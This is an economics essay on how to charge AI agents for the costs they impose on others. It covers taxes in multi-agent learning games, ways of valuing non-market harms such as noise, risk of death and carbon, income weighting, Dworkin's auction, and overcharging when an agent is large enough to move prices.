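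One test of LOPT was a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. Without compensation, no agent has a reason to pull it. In the two-agent version, one agent must pull the lever, so the best total is 9. In the three-agent version, two must pull it, so the best total is 8. LOPT reached the best total in both versions by taxing the agent that escaped and rewarding those that pulled the lever. Ordinary learning agents failed completely. A rival method in which agents learned to reward one another came close, but its results were less stable.

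In a second game, Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, and apples stop growing if nobody clears waste from the water. Clearing waste earns nothing. In an episode with five agents, one agent became a full-time cleaner, two split their time between cleaning and picking, and two only picked. The planner taxed the pickers heavily and gave the cleaner a large allowance.

These results show that taxes can change what selfish agents learn to do. They are weaker evidence that the taxes measured the harm, because the planner's reward depended on the agents' total reward and not on the accuracy of each tax. Hua and colleagues prove that maximising the total also makes each tax match the harm, but their proof ignores how agents influence one another. The planner could also see every agent's rewards, which a real regulator can't. Hua and colleagues leave a decentralised version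 to future work.

In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, the harmed party pays the agent to behave differently, as a laundry might pay a company that has the right to emit fumes to emit less. In the paper's simulations, even coarse payments could correct inefficient behaviour.

### Agents built on language models

A designer can also instruct agents built on language models to consider other people. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) compares such instructions with Pigouvian taxes in a simulation of farmers along the Amu Darya river in Central Asia. Farmers who irrigate more fields leave less water for those downstream and for the fish in the lake at the river's end. Changing the farmers' payoffs influenced behaviour more than telling language models to act rationally, altruistically or somewhere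 in between. But in the version with taxes, a solver calculated the farmers' best choices, so the comparison does not show how language models would respond to a tax.

Charges may still be necessary even as models become more capable. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a shared renewable resource and stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

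*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested penalties that agents impose on one another. Four agents played ten rounds of a game in which each could keep its tokens or contribute them to a common pool. In one version, they could also pay to penalise others after seeing everyone's contributions. This option helps sustain cooperation among people, but it did not increase contributions among language-model agents at any model size. The agents may have penalised the wrong players, since only the model with 32 billion parameters tended to target those who had contributed least. A tax set by a regulator might therefore work better.

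## How can things that are never sold be given a price?

The catalyst example used an invented figure of 300 dollars for the damage from each furnace run. To estimate the real figure, a designer could look at what people pay to avoid similar harms, ask them what they would pay, or model the damage and value each part of it.

### House prices and wages

Nobody sells quiet by itself, but houses in quiet streets cost more. To measure how much more, a researcher collects sale prices along with each house's size, age, neighbourhood and noise level, then estimates how the price changes with noise when everything else stays the same. In 2004, the economist Jon Nelson combined 33 such estimates from 23 airports in the United States and Canada. On average, each extra decibel lowered a house's price by about 0.58 percent.

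If an agent's delivery drones permanently added 3 decibels to a street of 50 houses worth 400,000 dollars each, the loss would be 348,000 dollars by this estimate. As with the rent on a machine, the charge for one year would be only the interest on that sum, or 17,400 dollars at 5 percent. The method includes only the harm that buyers notice, and it leaves out people who work or go to school in the street. It may also understate the harm to a quiet neighbourhood, because people who don't mind noise are more likely to live near airports.

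Wages can show how much people value their own safety. Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen compared men's 1967 pay across dangerous occupations, allowing for differences such as education and age. Men accepted about 176 dollars more a year for an additional one-in-a-thousand risk of death. A thousand men would together give up 176,000 dollars to prevent one expected death among them. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life.

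The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used a higher figure, based mostly on later wage studies. EPA (2023) puts it at 10.05 million in 2020 dollars. At that value, 10,000 people would each pay about 1,005 dollars to reduce their own risk of death by one in 10,000. The invented charge of 300 dollars a run would then correspond to a risk of death of about three in a billion for each of 10,000 neighbours.

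Thaler and Rosen's figure is only about 1.4 million dollars in 2020 money, probably in part because they studied unusually dangerous jobs, which attract people who mind risk less. Wages are also a poor guide when workers don't know the risks or have no other job to go to.

### Surveys

Many Americans who would never visit Alaska cared about the wildlife killed by the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, but no market recorded this. Richard Carson and colleagues therefore interviewed about a thousand people for the state of Alaska. They described the damage and a programme of escort ships that would prevent a similar spill over the next ten years. They then asked each person whether they would vote for the programme if it meant paying a one-off tax, and varied the amount from person to person. About two thirds said yes at 10 dollars and one third at 120. From these answers, the researchers estimated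 that the median household would pay about 31 dollars, which comes to 2.8 billion dollars across the country.

Nobody in such a survey actually pays, and some answers hardly depend on the size of the harm. In another study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was 80 dollars for 2,000 birds, 78 for 20,000 and 88 for 200,000. An agent charged on this basis would pay only 10% more for killing 100 times as many birds. Careful researchers now test whether the people they survey would pay more to prevent a larger harm.

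### Paying to keep something and accepting money to lose it

In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler gave some participants a mug and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The median was 7.12 dollars. Other participants could buy a mug, and the median price they were willing to pay was 2.87 dollars. A third group chose between receiving a mug and receiving money, and valued the mug at 3.12 dollars. The owners and the third group had the same choice, to leave with a mug or with money, so merely owning the mug seems to have raised its value.

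John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that the price people demanded to give something up was on average about seven times what they would pay for it. The gap was larger for goods that people don't normally buy. Ownership is one cause, and another is that people can pay only as much as they have but can demand any amount. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can be very large when nothing else would replace the thing lost.

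How to measure harm depends on what people were entitled to. If an agent outbids someone for computing time, she loses only the chance to buy it, so the most she would have paid measures her loss. If the agent pollutes air that people have a right to breathe, the measure is the least they would accept as compensation. The formula for the cost to others didn't need this distinction because it assumed that what people would pay does not depend on their wealth, which makes the two amounts equal. A family that would pay 5,000 dollars to keep its only photograph of a grandparent might refuse to sell it for less than 20,000. If an agent burned the photograph, the loss would then be 20,000 dollars.

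Surveys usually ask about willingness to pay anyway. An expert panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow recommended this in 1993 because it gives the more conservative figure. The *Exxon Valdez* survey also asked about willingness to pay, although the public had never agreed to the spill, so its figure of 2.8 billion dollars is probably less than what people lost. A cautious designer should adjust such figures upwards.

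### Modelling the damage from carbon dioxide

House prices and surveys are of little help with carbon dioxide, because the harm is spread across the world and over centuries. Economists instead estimate the social cost of carbon, the total damage from emitting one more ton. EPA did this in four steps:

1. Project population, income and emissions as far as 2300.
2. Use a climate model to calculate how much one more ton would change temperatures.
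3. Estimate the resulting damage, such as deaths from heat or lost crops, in money.
4. Discount future damage to its value in the year of the emission.

The agency repeated the calculation many times with different assumptions and averaged the results of three models of damage. Deaths, unlike crops, have no market price, so the calculation relies on the value of a statistical life. Deaths from heat and cold make up the largest share of the total in two of the three models.

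The discount rate comes from a formula by the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*

Here *ρ* is how much people prefer benefits merely because they come sooner, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they become richer. If *ρ* is 0.2 percent, *g* is 1.5 percent and *η* is 1.2, the discount rate is 2 percent. Small differences in the rate matter greatly over long periods. At a constant 2.5 percent, 100 dollars of damage a century from now counts as about 8 dollars today, but at 1.5 percent it counts as about 23.

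According to EIA's *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour of U.S. electricity generation?*, gas-fired plants in the United States emitted 790 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2023 while generating 1.806 billion megawatt-hours, or about 0.437 tons per megawatt-hour. The table multiplies this rate by the EPA's per-ton estimates, which change over time, for emissions in 2026, in 2020 dollars. The last column gives the charge for the 5 megawatt-hours that the catalyst agent's furnace uses.

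| Discount rate | Damage per ton | Charge per megawatt-hour | Charge for the furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $133 | $58 | $291 |
| 2.0% | $215 | $94 | $470 |
| 1.5% | $365 | $160 | $798 |

The electricity itself cost 1,000 dollars, so at the middle rate the carbon charge would raise that bill by nearly half.

The choice of power plant matters as much as the discount rate. Coal plants emitted about 1.05 tons per megawatt-hour, which would make the charge 226 dollars at the middle rate. The charge should be based on the emissions of whichever plant generates more because of the agent, which can change from hour to hour. The gas figure also leaves out methane that leaks before the gas is burned. A leak equal to 2 percent of the methane the plant burned would add about 7 dollars per megawatt-hour.

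### What governments use

Friedman reported in the *New York Times* that the official US estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was 42 dollars under Obama, less than 5 in Trump's first term and 190 under Biden. The low figure came partly from trying to count only damage within the United States and from discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. A measure of the cost to others should count damage in every country. Ng and colleagues charged their oil refineries 190 dollars a ton, which matches the Biden-era figure.

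Federal agencies have had no uniform dollar value for greenhouse gas emissions since 2025. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that they would need to put a dollar value on these emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. He argued that such values are too uncertain and would mislead the public. The uncertainties he listed included future economic growth, the right discount rate and whether emissions from human activity are changing the climate at all.

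In January 2026, the EPA also stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that its earlier methods gave "false precision and confidence". EPA administrator Lee Zeldin wrote that the agency would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits, according to ABC News (2026). Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), a critical commentary, argues that later rules contradict him because the agency no longer estimates how many lives they would save.

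Uncertainty is a good reason to give a range, but it doesn't make zero a better estimate. In the large majority of the EPA's simulations, an additional ton of emissions does more harm than good. In 2008, a US court sent back a fuel economy rule that gave no value to cutting carbon emissions, because it found that there was a range of possible values but that the value was "certainly not zero".

Other estimates are higher or still rising. Germany's environment agency recommended 300 euros a ton for emissions in 2024, or 880 if the welfare of future people counts as much as that of people today. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* describes a 2026 scientific review that found economists had substantially underestimated the damage from each ton.

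### Goods that many people use at once

When an agent uses a litre of solvent, only one other person has to go without it, but when it pollutes the air, everyone who breathes that air loses something. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that the shadow price of such a shared good is the sum of what one more unit is worth to each person. For the 10,000 households that each lose 3 cents per furnace run, that sum is 300 dollars.

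In 1919, Erik Lindahl proposed charging each person a separate price for a shared good, based on what it is worth to that person. *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2025) gives an example in which Erik can write a paper at a cost of 4. The paper would be worth 3 to Paul and 2 to William, which together is more than the cost, so Erik should write it. Under Lindahl prices, Paul must pay no more than 3 and William no more than 2, and their payments must add up to at least 4. For instance, Paul could pay 2.5 and William 1.5.

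To set these prices, someone has to know what the paper is worth to each reader. Samuelson warned that people would have a selfish reason "to give false signals" about how much they value something. If William claimed that the paper was worth only 1 to him, Erik could still write it, and William would pay less. People who expect compensation for pollution instead have an incentive to exaggerate their losses.

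Pivot payments remove the incentive to lie. Without William, Paul's value of 3 would not cover the cost of 4, so Erik would not write the paper. William's participation therefore costs Paul and Erik 1 in total, which is William's pivot payment. By the same reasoning, Paul's is 2. Neither man can lower his payment by understating his value unless he understates it so much that Erik doesn't write the paper.

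These payments are also the lowest Lindahl prices that each reader could face, since William must pay at least 1 if Paul pays his maximum of 3. Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that such payments always equal the lowest Lindahl prices, for both shared and private goods. They also prove that Lindahl prices always exist. Lindahl prices can differ between people and need not rise in proportion to quantity. An ordinary market has the same price per unit for everyone, which helps explain why market prices can exceed the cost to others. In the example with three identical objects, the buyer with one object paid 8 but cost the other buyer only 2, and his Lindahl price could be exactly 2.

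A designer still can't just look up the price, because Lindahl prices require knowing everybody's values and pivot payments require people to report them. As with the swap of the book for the stamps, the pivot payments also leave a shortfall. Paul and William pay 3 in total, but Erik receives 5, the full value of the paper to its readers, so the shortfall is 2.

If an agent deletes the finished paper before anyone reads it, the others lose 5, the sum of its value to both readers. If the agent only prevents Erik from starting, they lose 1, because he saves the cost of writing it.

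### Things that perhaps should not have a price

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value different things in different ways. People may value a tool for its use, but they owe a person respect, which differs from use value in kind, not just in amount. She also objects to calculating the value of life from wages. A parent who takes a dangerous job to support a family may be fulfilling a duty, and the wage does not show what the parent thinks a life is worth.

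Michael Sandel argues in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that a price can change how people treat a thing. He cites a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which some day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Sandel thinks this happened because parents had come to see the fine as a fee for a service.

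An agent that maximises its task's value minus its charges treats every charge as a fee it can choose to pay. If the charge for disabling a smoke alarm is 500 dollars, the agent will disable the alarm whenever doing so adds more than 500 dollars to the task's value. A designer who never wants the alarm disabled needs a rule that forbids it.

Many economists reply that the trade-off remains even if no one sets a price. A town that declines to spend $2 million on a crash barrier expected to save one life acts as if preventing that death were worth less than $2 million. Leaving such values unstated can make decisions inconsistent. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 life-saving measures in the United States and estimated that moving money to the most effective ones could save about 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost.

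This reply is convincing for small risks spread over many people, where some trade-off is unavoidable. It does not justify charging an agent 10 million dollars for killing someone. Under the federal guidance that EPA quotes, the value of a statistical life applies only to small changes in risk and has "no application to an identifiable individual". Many people would accept a tiny extra risk for money but not certain death for any sum.

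Consent raises a different problem, because paying someone afterwards does not replace asking them first. A surgeon who operates without permission wrongs the patient, even if the patient would have agreed to the operation for the amount paid. An agent that needs consent should therefore have to get it before it acts.

Even on economic grounds, market prices are a poor measure of the value of political control, because the price of a vote leaves out the harm that selling it does to other people. One vote rarely decides an election, so a voter might sell hers for 10 dollars. An agent could then buy a majority of a million votes for about 5 million dollars, and everyone would lose control of their government, including those who refused to sell.

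### When no estimate exists

A sum of charges treats any effect without a price as if its price were zero. EPA acknowledges that its own estimates do this by leaving out most damage from extreme weather and all damage from ocean acidification. Such omissions can be large. Eos' *With the Ocean Included, the Social Cost of Carbon Doubles* describes a study by Bernardo Bastien-Olvera and colleagues that included damage to fisheries, corals, mangroves and ports in an existing model. This raised the model's estimate of the social cost of carbon from 51 to 97 dollars a ton.

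An agent should therefore record a missing price as unknown. It can then calculate how large the harm would have to be to change its decision. For example, one plan might be worth $25,000 after all known charges but release an untested compound into a stream, while another is worth $24,000 and releases nothing. The first plan is better only if the compound does less than $1,000 of harm. The agent may be able to settle this with an estimate for a similar compound, a method called benefit transfer. The EPA uses this method to estimate the value of a statistical life in countries that have few studies of their own.

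If the harm could plausibly be more or less than 1,000 dollars, the agent should choose the plan without the release or ask a person to decide. If the damage could be permanent and a test is due soon, waiting has a quasi-option value, as with the forest.

A designer could instead set a very high default price for every unknown effect, but then the agent could not do anything. Every action has countless effects that nobody has valued, such as the warm air that leaves the furnace room. Someone has to decide which are serious enough to investigate, so the designer again has to anticipate what might go wrong.

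## Does a price count everyone's losses equally?

Suppose an agent needs a tank of water to cool some machines, and two towns each have one for sale. In the first town, Anna would pay 20 dollars for the tank so she can water her lawn. In the second, Ben needs the water to drink but can spare only 5 dollars. The agent has to outbid one of them, which takes about 20 dollars in Anna's town or 5 in Ben's, so an agent that pays market prices buys the tank in Ben's town.

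The price counts Anna's loss as four times Ben's because she would give up four times as much money. But she has far more money, so each dollar matters less to her. The argument that prices equal the cost to others avoids this problem through the assumption that what people would pay does not depend on their wealth, which is plainly false for drinking water.

### Weighting losses by income

To compare losses of welfare, a designer has to estimate how much a dollar matters to each person. Let *L*ᵢ be person *i*'s loss in money, *y*ᵢ that person's income and *y*₀ the median income. The weighted cost is

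Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *L*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = (*y*₀ / *y*ᵢ)^*η*

Here *η* is the same number as in Ramsey's formula for the discount rate. If *η* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. Suppose the median income is 50,000 dollars, Anna earns 200,000 and Ben earns 12,500.

| *η* | Anna's weight | Anna's weighted loss | Ben's weight | Ben's weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $20.00 | 1 | $5.00 |
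| 0.5 | 0.5 | $10.00 | 2 | $10.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | $5.00 | 4 | $20.00 |
| 1.3 | 0.16 | $3.30 | 6.06 | $30.31 |
| 1.4 | 0.14 | $2.87 | 6.96 | $34.82 |

Ben's loss is greater whenever *η* is above 0.5. The *Green Book supplementary guidance* from HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. At any of these values, an agent that faced the weighted cost would buy Anna's tank.

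Weights also change how a designer should treat payments, because buyers' losses and sellers' gains from a price rise cancel out in a plain sum of dollars but not in a weighted one. Suppose an agent's purchases raise the water bills of 1,000 households like Ben's by a dollar each, and the money goes to shareholders like Anna. If *η* is 1, the households' loss counts as 4,000 dollars and the shareholders' gain as only 250. *Circular A-4* (2023), guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), therefore told US agencies to count both sides of every transfer if they used weights.

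The seller's income matters for the same reason. If the owner of the tank in Ben's town is as poor as Ben, the 5 dollars she receives from the agent count for as much as his loss. A price list doesn't show who went without the water or who received the money. A designer could use average local incomes instead, but they would be only a rough guide.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists who add up dollars without adjusting for income often rely on a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. If cooling the machines is worth 12 dollars to the agent's owner, taking Ben's tank passes, because the owner could pay Ben more than 5 dollars and still come out ahead. But the agent pays the seller, and Ben goes thirsty without being compensated.

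Hicks argued that over many decisions most people would gain more than they lost. But the losses may not fall at random when an agent pays market prices. The agent looks for the cheapest resources, and things are often cheap where people have little to spend, so the same people could lose again and again.

The test can also favour whoever already owns the water. Suppose Ben owned a tank and would not sell it for less than 50 dollars. Anna's 20 dollars could not compensate him, so transferring the tank to her would fail the test. If Anna owned it instead, Ben's 5 dollars could not compensate her, so transferring it to him would also fail.

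Hendren (2020) points out that the Kaldor-Hicks test is mathematically equivalent to giving everyone a weight of 1. OMB's guidance likewise treats a plain sum of dollars as one choice of weights among others. *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* argues for different weights because a plain sum is biased against the poor as a measure of welfare if an extra dollar matters less to people with higher incomes.

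### Weights or taxes

The economist Arnold Harberger objected in 1978 that weights could justify very wasteful projects. If *η* is 1, a dollar for Ben counts as much as 16 for Anna, so a plan that cost her 15 dollars to save him one would count as an improvement. Both would be better off if Anna gave Ben some of the 15 dollars instead.

The same reasoning applies to the two tanks. If the agent buys Anna's tank, she loses 20 dollars' worth of water and Ben loses nothing. If it buys Ben's tank and Anna gives him 10 dollars, she loses 10 dollars and he ends up 5 dollars ahead. Many economists conclude that decisions about resources should follow ordinary prices, and that governments should help poor people separately through taxes and benefits.

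This works only if someone pays Ben and he can buy water with the money. If the agent took the last tank in town, 10 dollars would not help him. Taxes and benefits also have costs. Hendren notes that lower taxes on high earners tend to raise their incomes, which recovers part of the lost revenue, while extra support for poor people can cost a government more than it pays out. If getting one more dollar to Ben cost taxpayers 1.50 dollars, avoiding a dollar of harm to him would be worth 1.50 dollars even to someone who cared only about efficiency. That would justify a weight of 1.5, much less than the 4 in the table.

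*On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1980) summarises Harberger's other objection, that weights can lead to tax rates that fall as income rises, which the public considers unfair. This is a problem more for designing income tax than for measuring harm.

Thirteen former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and two editors of its journal raised a more practical objection in *Former SBCA presidents on Circular A-4* (Harberger, Zerbe, Jenkins and colleagues, 2023). They argued that economists have no agreed principles for comparing one person's welfare with another's, and that government agencies rarely know how costs and benefits are distributed. The lack of data would also be a serious problem for a weighted price charge.

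Ordinary prices are easiest to defend when the losses are small and everyone lives under the same working tax system. This is much harder when an agent's owner lives in one country and Ben in another, because no government is likely to move money between them.

### What official guidance recommends

The final *Circular A-4*, issued in November 2023, let US agencies use weights with *η* set at 1.4 if they also presented the unweighted totals. It excluded the value of a statistical life from this weighting because agencies already used the same figure for everyone. An agent's designer should also use a single figure. If the agent valued each person's safety at what that person would pay for it, it would have a reason to send its fumes to poor neighbourhoods.

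According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the new guidance applied to proposed regulations starting in March 2024. The White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (January 2025) required OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. Harberger and colleagues had warned that a later administration would probably replace guidance that seemed to favour particular policies.

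HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells British officials to start from market prices, as a price charge does, when they estimate opportunity cost. They may then weight the results with *η* at 1.3, but they must show the weighted and unweighted figures side by side. An agent could do the same. The choice of weights doesn't matter when both totals favour the same plan. If they favour different plans, as they do for Anna and Ben, the agent can ask a person to decide.

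### Dworkin's auction

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended prices on grounds of fairness in *Equality of Resources* (1981). He argued that, for people to have equal shares of resources, what one person takes should be measured by how important it is to others. An auction reveals this because the winner has to pay more than anyone else would. Someone who wants things in high demand must pay a lot for them, while someone with less popular tastes pays little (*Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being*, Pomona College course notes, 2022).

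Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors on an island where nobody owns anything. An auctioneer gives each of them the same number of clamshells to use as money. He adjusts the prices until everything sells and no survivor would prefer another's bundle of goods to her own. Dworkin called this last condition the envy test.

The envy test isn't enough by itself. The auctioneer could exchange everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, and divide these into identical bundles. Nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle, but a survivor who disliked both could reasonably complain. In an auction, his bids would have helped determine what was on offer.

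The argument also depends on the survivors starting with equal numbers of clamshells. If one survivor started with 16 times as many as another, he could outbid her for drinking water and pour it on his lawn. The price would then reflect his wealth as well as the water's importance to each of them. Dworkin's argument therefore supports charging market prices only among people with roughly equal means. It would apply even less if the agent itself held most of the wealth.

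For small losses, the weights in the table estimate what people would bid if they had equal means. With *η* equal to 1, a dollar would matter four times as much to Anna if she had the median income, so she would bid about 5 dollars for the same benefit to her lawn. Ben, at the median income, would bid about 20 dollars for his drinking water. These bids equal their weighted losses.

Critics object that equal money does not make people equal if their needs differ. A survivor who can't walk, for example, may have to spend most of her clamshells on a wheelchair. Dworkin replied that the survivors could also buy insurance. He asked how much cover people would buy if they had equal money and all faced the same risk of disability. The government would collect the premium for that cover as a tax and pay the benefits to disabled people.

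Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* questions whether insurance satisfies the envy test, since someone who cannot work may receive a generous payment and still envy people who can. It suggests that Dworkin could drop the test here and define equal shares as the bundles people buy, along with the risks they choose to insure against.

Weights that depend only on income also ignore differences in need. If an illness doubled the amount of water Ben needed, the weight given to his losses would stay the same. HM Treasury adjusts household incomes for the number of adults and children before it calculates weights, and a designer could make a similar adjustment for the costs of illness.

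### Those who cannot bid

People who will be born in 2100 can't bid for water today. Prices partly reflect future people's needs because an owner may keep a resource to sell to them later, but because of interest rates, distant needs have little influence on today's prices.

Part of the usual discount rate works like a distributional weight. In Ramsey's formula, the term *ηg* reduces the value of future losses because people are likely to be richer by then. The UK guidance inconsistently sets *η* at 1.3 for comparisons between income groups and 1.0 for discounting. A pound lost today by someone with twice the median income therefore counts as 41 pence, whereas the *ηg* term alone would reduce it to 50 pence if she lived in a future where everyone was twice as rich.

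The rest of the discount rate reduces the weight given to future losses even if the people who suffer them are poor. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends a total rate of 3.5 percent a year for the first 30 years and lower rates after that. A loss of 100 pounds in 30 years therefore counts as about 36 pounds today.

Some people alive now are outside the market too. A farmer may draw water from a river without a legal right to it. If an agent buys the official rights and diverts the river, the farmer receives no payment and the price doesn't include his loss. A designer who estimated that loss would still have to choose a weight for it. For someone with a hundredth of the median income, the weight is 100 if *η* is 1 and about 630 if *η* is 1.4. OMB acknowledged that its formula might need changes for regulations with international effects, and *The Green Book* counts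 costs and benefits to UK society, so neither gives a weight that the designer could use unchanged for a farmer abroad.

Animals have no money. The price of a hen reflects what people would pay for its eggs and meat, and a survey such as the one after the *Exxon Valdez* spill records how much people care about wildlife. Neither measures what the animals lose. Weights based on income can't correct this, because animals have no income and make no bids to weight. If animal suffering matters in itself, a designer has to add a separate charge for it or forbid the agent to cause it.

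Governments can also appoint someone to act for those who cannot bid. In Australia, a public official, the Commonwealth Environmental Water Holder, owns rights to river water and uses them to protect wetlands and wildlife. The official can keep water that farmers or companies would otherwise have bought, but politicians decide how much money to spend on these rights. A town could similarly protect Ben by reserving enough drinking water for every resident and letting the agent bid only for the rest.

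## What does the charge measure when the agent is large enough to move prices?

An agent that took one of the three computing hours at the lowest clearing price paid 4 dollars, exactly what the others lost. Suppose it takes two hours instead, which it values at 10 and 8 dollars. The buyers who value an hour at 7 and 4 dollars now go without, so the others lose 11 dollars. The lowest clearing price is now 7 dollars, because at any lower price the buyer who values an hour at 7 would still want one. The agent therefore pays 14 dollars, 3 more than the others lose.

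The two hours were worth different amounts to the people who lost them, but the market has one price for both, and it has to be high enough to deter the buyer who values an hour more. The agent is therefore charged more than those people lost. Gul and Stacchetti proved that the lowest clearing prices can overstate the loss but never understate it. The prices from before the agent arrived, at most 4 dollars an hour or 8 for two, understate it.

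### Three charges for the same purchase

Suppose other buyers want 1,000 − 50*p* litres of a solvent each month when the price is *p* dollars, and manufacturers supply 50*p* litres. The market clears at 10 dollars, with 500 litres sold. If an agent also takes *q* litres a month, supply has to cover both:

50*p* = 1,000 − 50*p* + *q*, so *p* = 10 + *q*/100

An agent that takes 200 litres raises the price to 12 dollars. Manufacturers then make 600 litres, 100 more than before, and the other buyers get 400, 100 fewer than before.

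Each litre costs the others the price at the point when the agent takes it. At that price, some manufacturer would spend just that much to make another litre, and some buyer would just be willing to give one up. The first litre costs them about 10 dollars and the last about 12, and the total is the area under the rising price:

∫₀²⁰⁰ (10 + *q*/100) d*q* = 2,000 + 200 = 2,200

Adding up the costs directly gives the same answer. Other buyers gave up 100 litres that were worth between 10 and 12 dollars a litre to them, or 1,100 dollars in total. Manufacturers spent another 1,100 dollars making the 100 extra litres.

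The old price would charge the agent 200 × 10 = 2,000 dollars, and the new price 200 × 12 = 2,400. In general, if *p*(*q*) is the price when the agent takes *q* units, the cost to others of taking *z* units is

*C*(*z*) = ∫₀ᶻ *p*(*q*) d*q*

The cost the agent imposes on others lies between the charge at the old price and the charge at the new price. The two charges are equal when the agent is too small to move the price. If the price rises linearly with the quantity the agent buys, the cost is that quantity times the average of the two prices.

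The size of the error depends on the agent's share of the market and on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in quantity when a price changes by 1 percent. As a fraction of the bill at the old price, the undercharge is roughly

(agent's purchase ÷ original sales) ÷ (2 × (demand elasticity + supply elasticity))

In the solvent market, the agent takes 40 percent of the original sales, and the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1 in absolute value at the original price. The undercharge is therefore 0.4 ÷ 4, or 10 percent of 2,000 dollars, which is 200 dollars. An agent that took 1 percent of the market would be undercharged by 0.25 percent.

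If manufacturers could not make more than 500 litres, every litre would have to come from another buyer, and the price would rise to 14 dollars.

| | Supply grows with the price | Supply fixed at 500 litres |
|---|---|---|
| New price | $12 | $14 |
| Charge at the old price | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost to others | $2,200 | $2,400 |
| Charge at the new price | $2,400 | $2,800 |
| Sellers' gain | $1,100 | $2,000 |
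| Other buyers' loss | $900 | $1,600 |

Many real markets fall between these columns, with supply that grows easily up to a limit. Suppose manufacturers can make at most 550 litres. The price then rises from 10 to 11 dollars over the agent's first 100 litres and from 11 to 13 over the next 100. The cost to others is 1,050 + 1,200 = 2,250 dollars, but charging the average of the old and new prices for all 200 litres would give 2,300. A designer who knows only the old and new prices will tend to overcharge an agent whose purchases push supply to its limit.

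### What the wrong price does to the agent's choices

Suppose a task needs all 200 litres and supply grows with the price. If the task is worth 2,100 dollars, a charge at the old price lets it go ahead, which leaves everyone together 100 dollars worse off. If the task is worth 2,300 dollars, a charge at the new price stops it, although it would have left everyone together 100 dollars better off.

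An outdated price list does more damage when the agent can choose how much to buy. Suppose the first litre is worth 16 dollars to the agent and each further litre is worth 2 cents less. An agent that pays the current price stops at 200 litres, where the next litre is worth 12 dollars to it and costs others 12 dollars. If its reward instead subtracts the old price of 10 dollars, it buys 300 litres. The extra 100 litres are worth 1,100 dollars to the agent and cost others 1,250 dollars.

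A charge that followed the rising price litre by litre would get both the last litre and the total right, but the designer would have to know how the price responds to purchases of every size. (An agent that foresees its own effect on the price has a further reason to hold back, which is a matter of manipulation.)

Whether an agent is large also depends on whether copies of the same system count as one agent. Suppose 200 separate agents take one litre each. Each moves the price by a cent and pays 12 dollars, almost exactly what its own litre costs everybody else, including the other agents. Together they pay 2,400 dollars, but the people outside the group lose only 2,200, because each agent pays as though it had arrived last, after the cheapest litres had gone. If one company runs all 200 as copies of the same system, the right charge for the company is 2,200 dollars, even though a designer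 who looked at any single copy would see the price move by only a cent.

### Who gains and who loses

The agent pays 2,400 dollars for something that cost the others 2,200, so as a group they are 200 dollars better off. The manufacturers gain 1,100 dollars and the other buyers lose 900.

The buyers lose 800 dollars by paying 2 dollars more for each of the 400 litres they still buy. They lose another 100 dollars by giving up 100 litres that were worth on average 1 dollar more to them than the old price. The manufacturers get 2 dollars more for each of the 500 litres they were already making and an average profit of 1 dollar on each of the 100 new ones.

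The 800 dollars is a pecuniary externality. It passes from one group to another, and no solvent, labour or machinery is lost. The economist Jacob Viner distinguished such effects from physical ones, such as smoke, in the early 1930s. When people from a city buy second homes in a village, young villagers can no longer afford a house, but the sellers get the higher price.

When an agent's purchase raises the market price, money moves from other buyers to sellers. Economists usually leave such transfers out of a corrective charge, because charging for the buyers' loss and ignoring the sellers' gain would prevent worthwhile trades. Suppose the agent already has 200 litres and another is worth 14 dollars to it. Taking that litre would cost the others 12 dollars. It would also raise the price by 1 cent on the 400 litres that other buyers still purchase, moving 4 dollars from them to the sellers.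 An agent charged 16 dollars would decline the litre, and 2 dollars of value would be lost.

It is also unclear whether the buyers were entitled to the original price of 10 dollars, which was low partly because the agent had not yet arrived. Each buyer's demand raises the price for the others, so if the agent owes them compensation for the higher price, they would seem to owe it to one another too.

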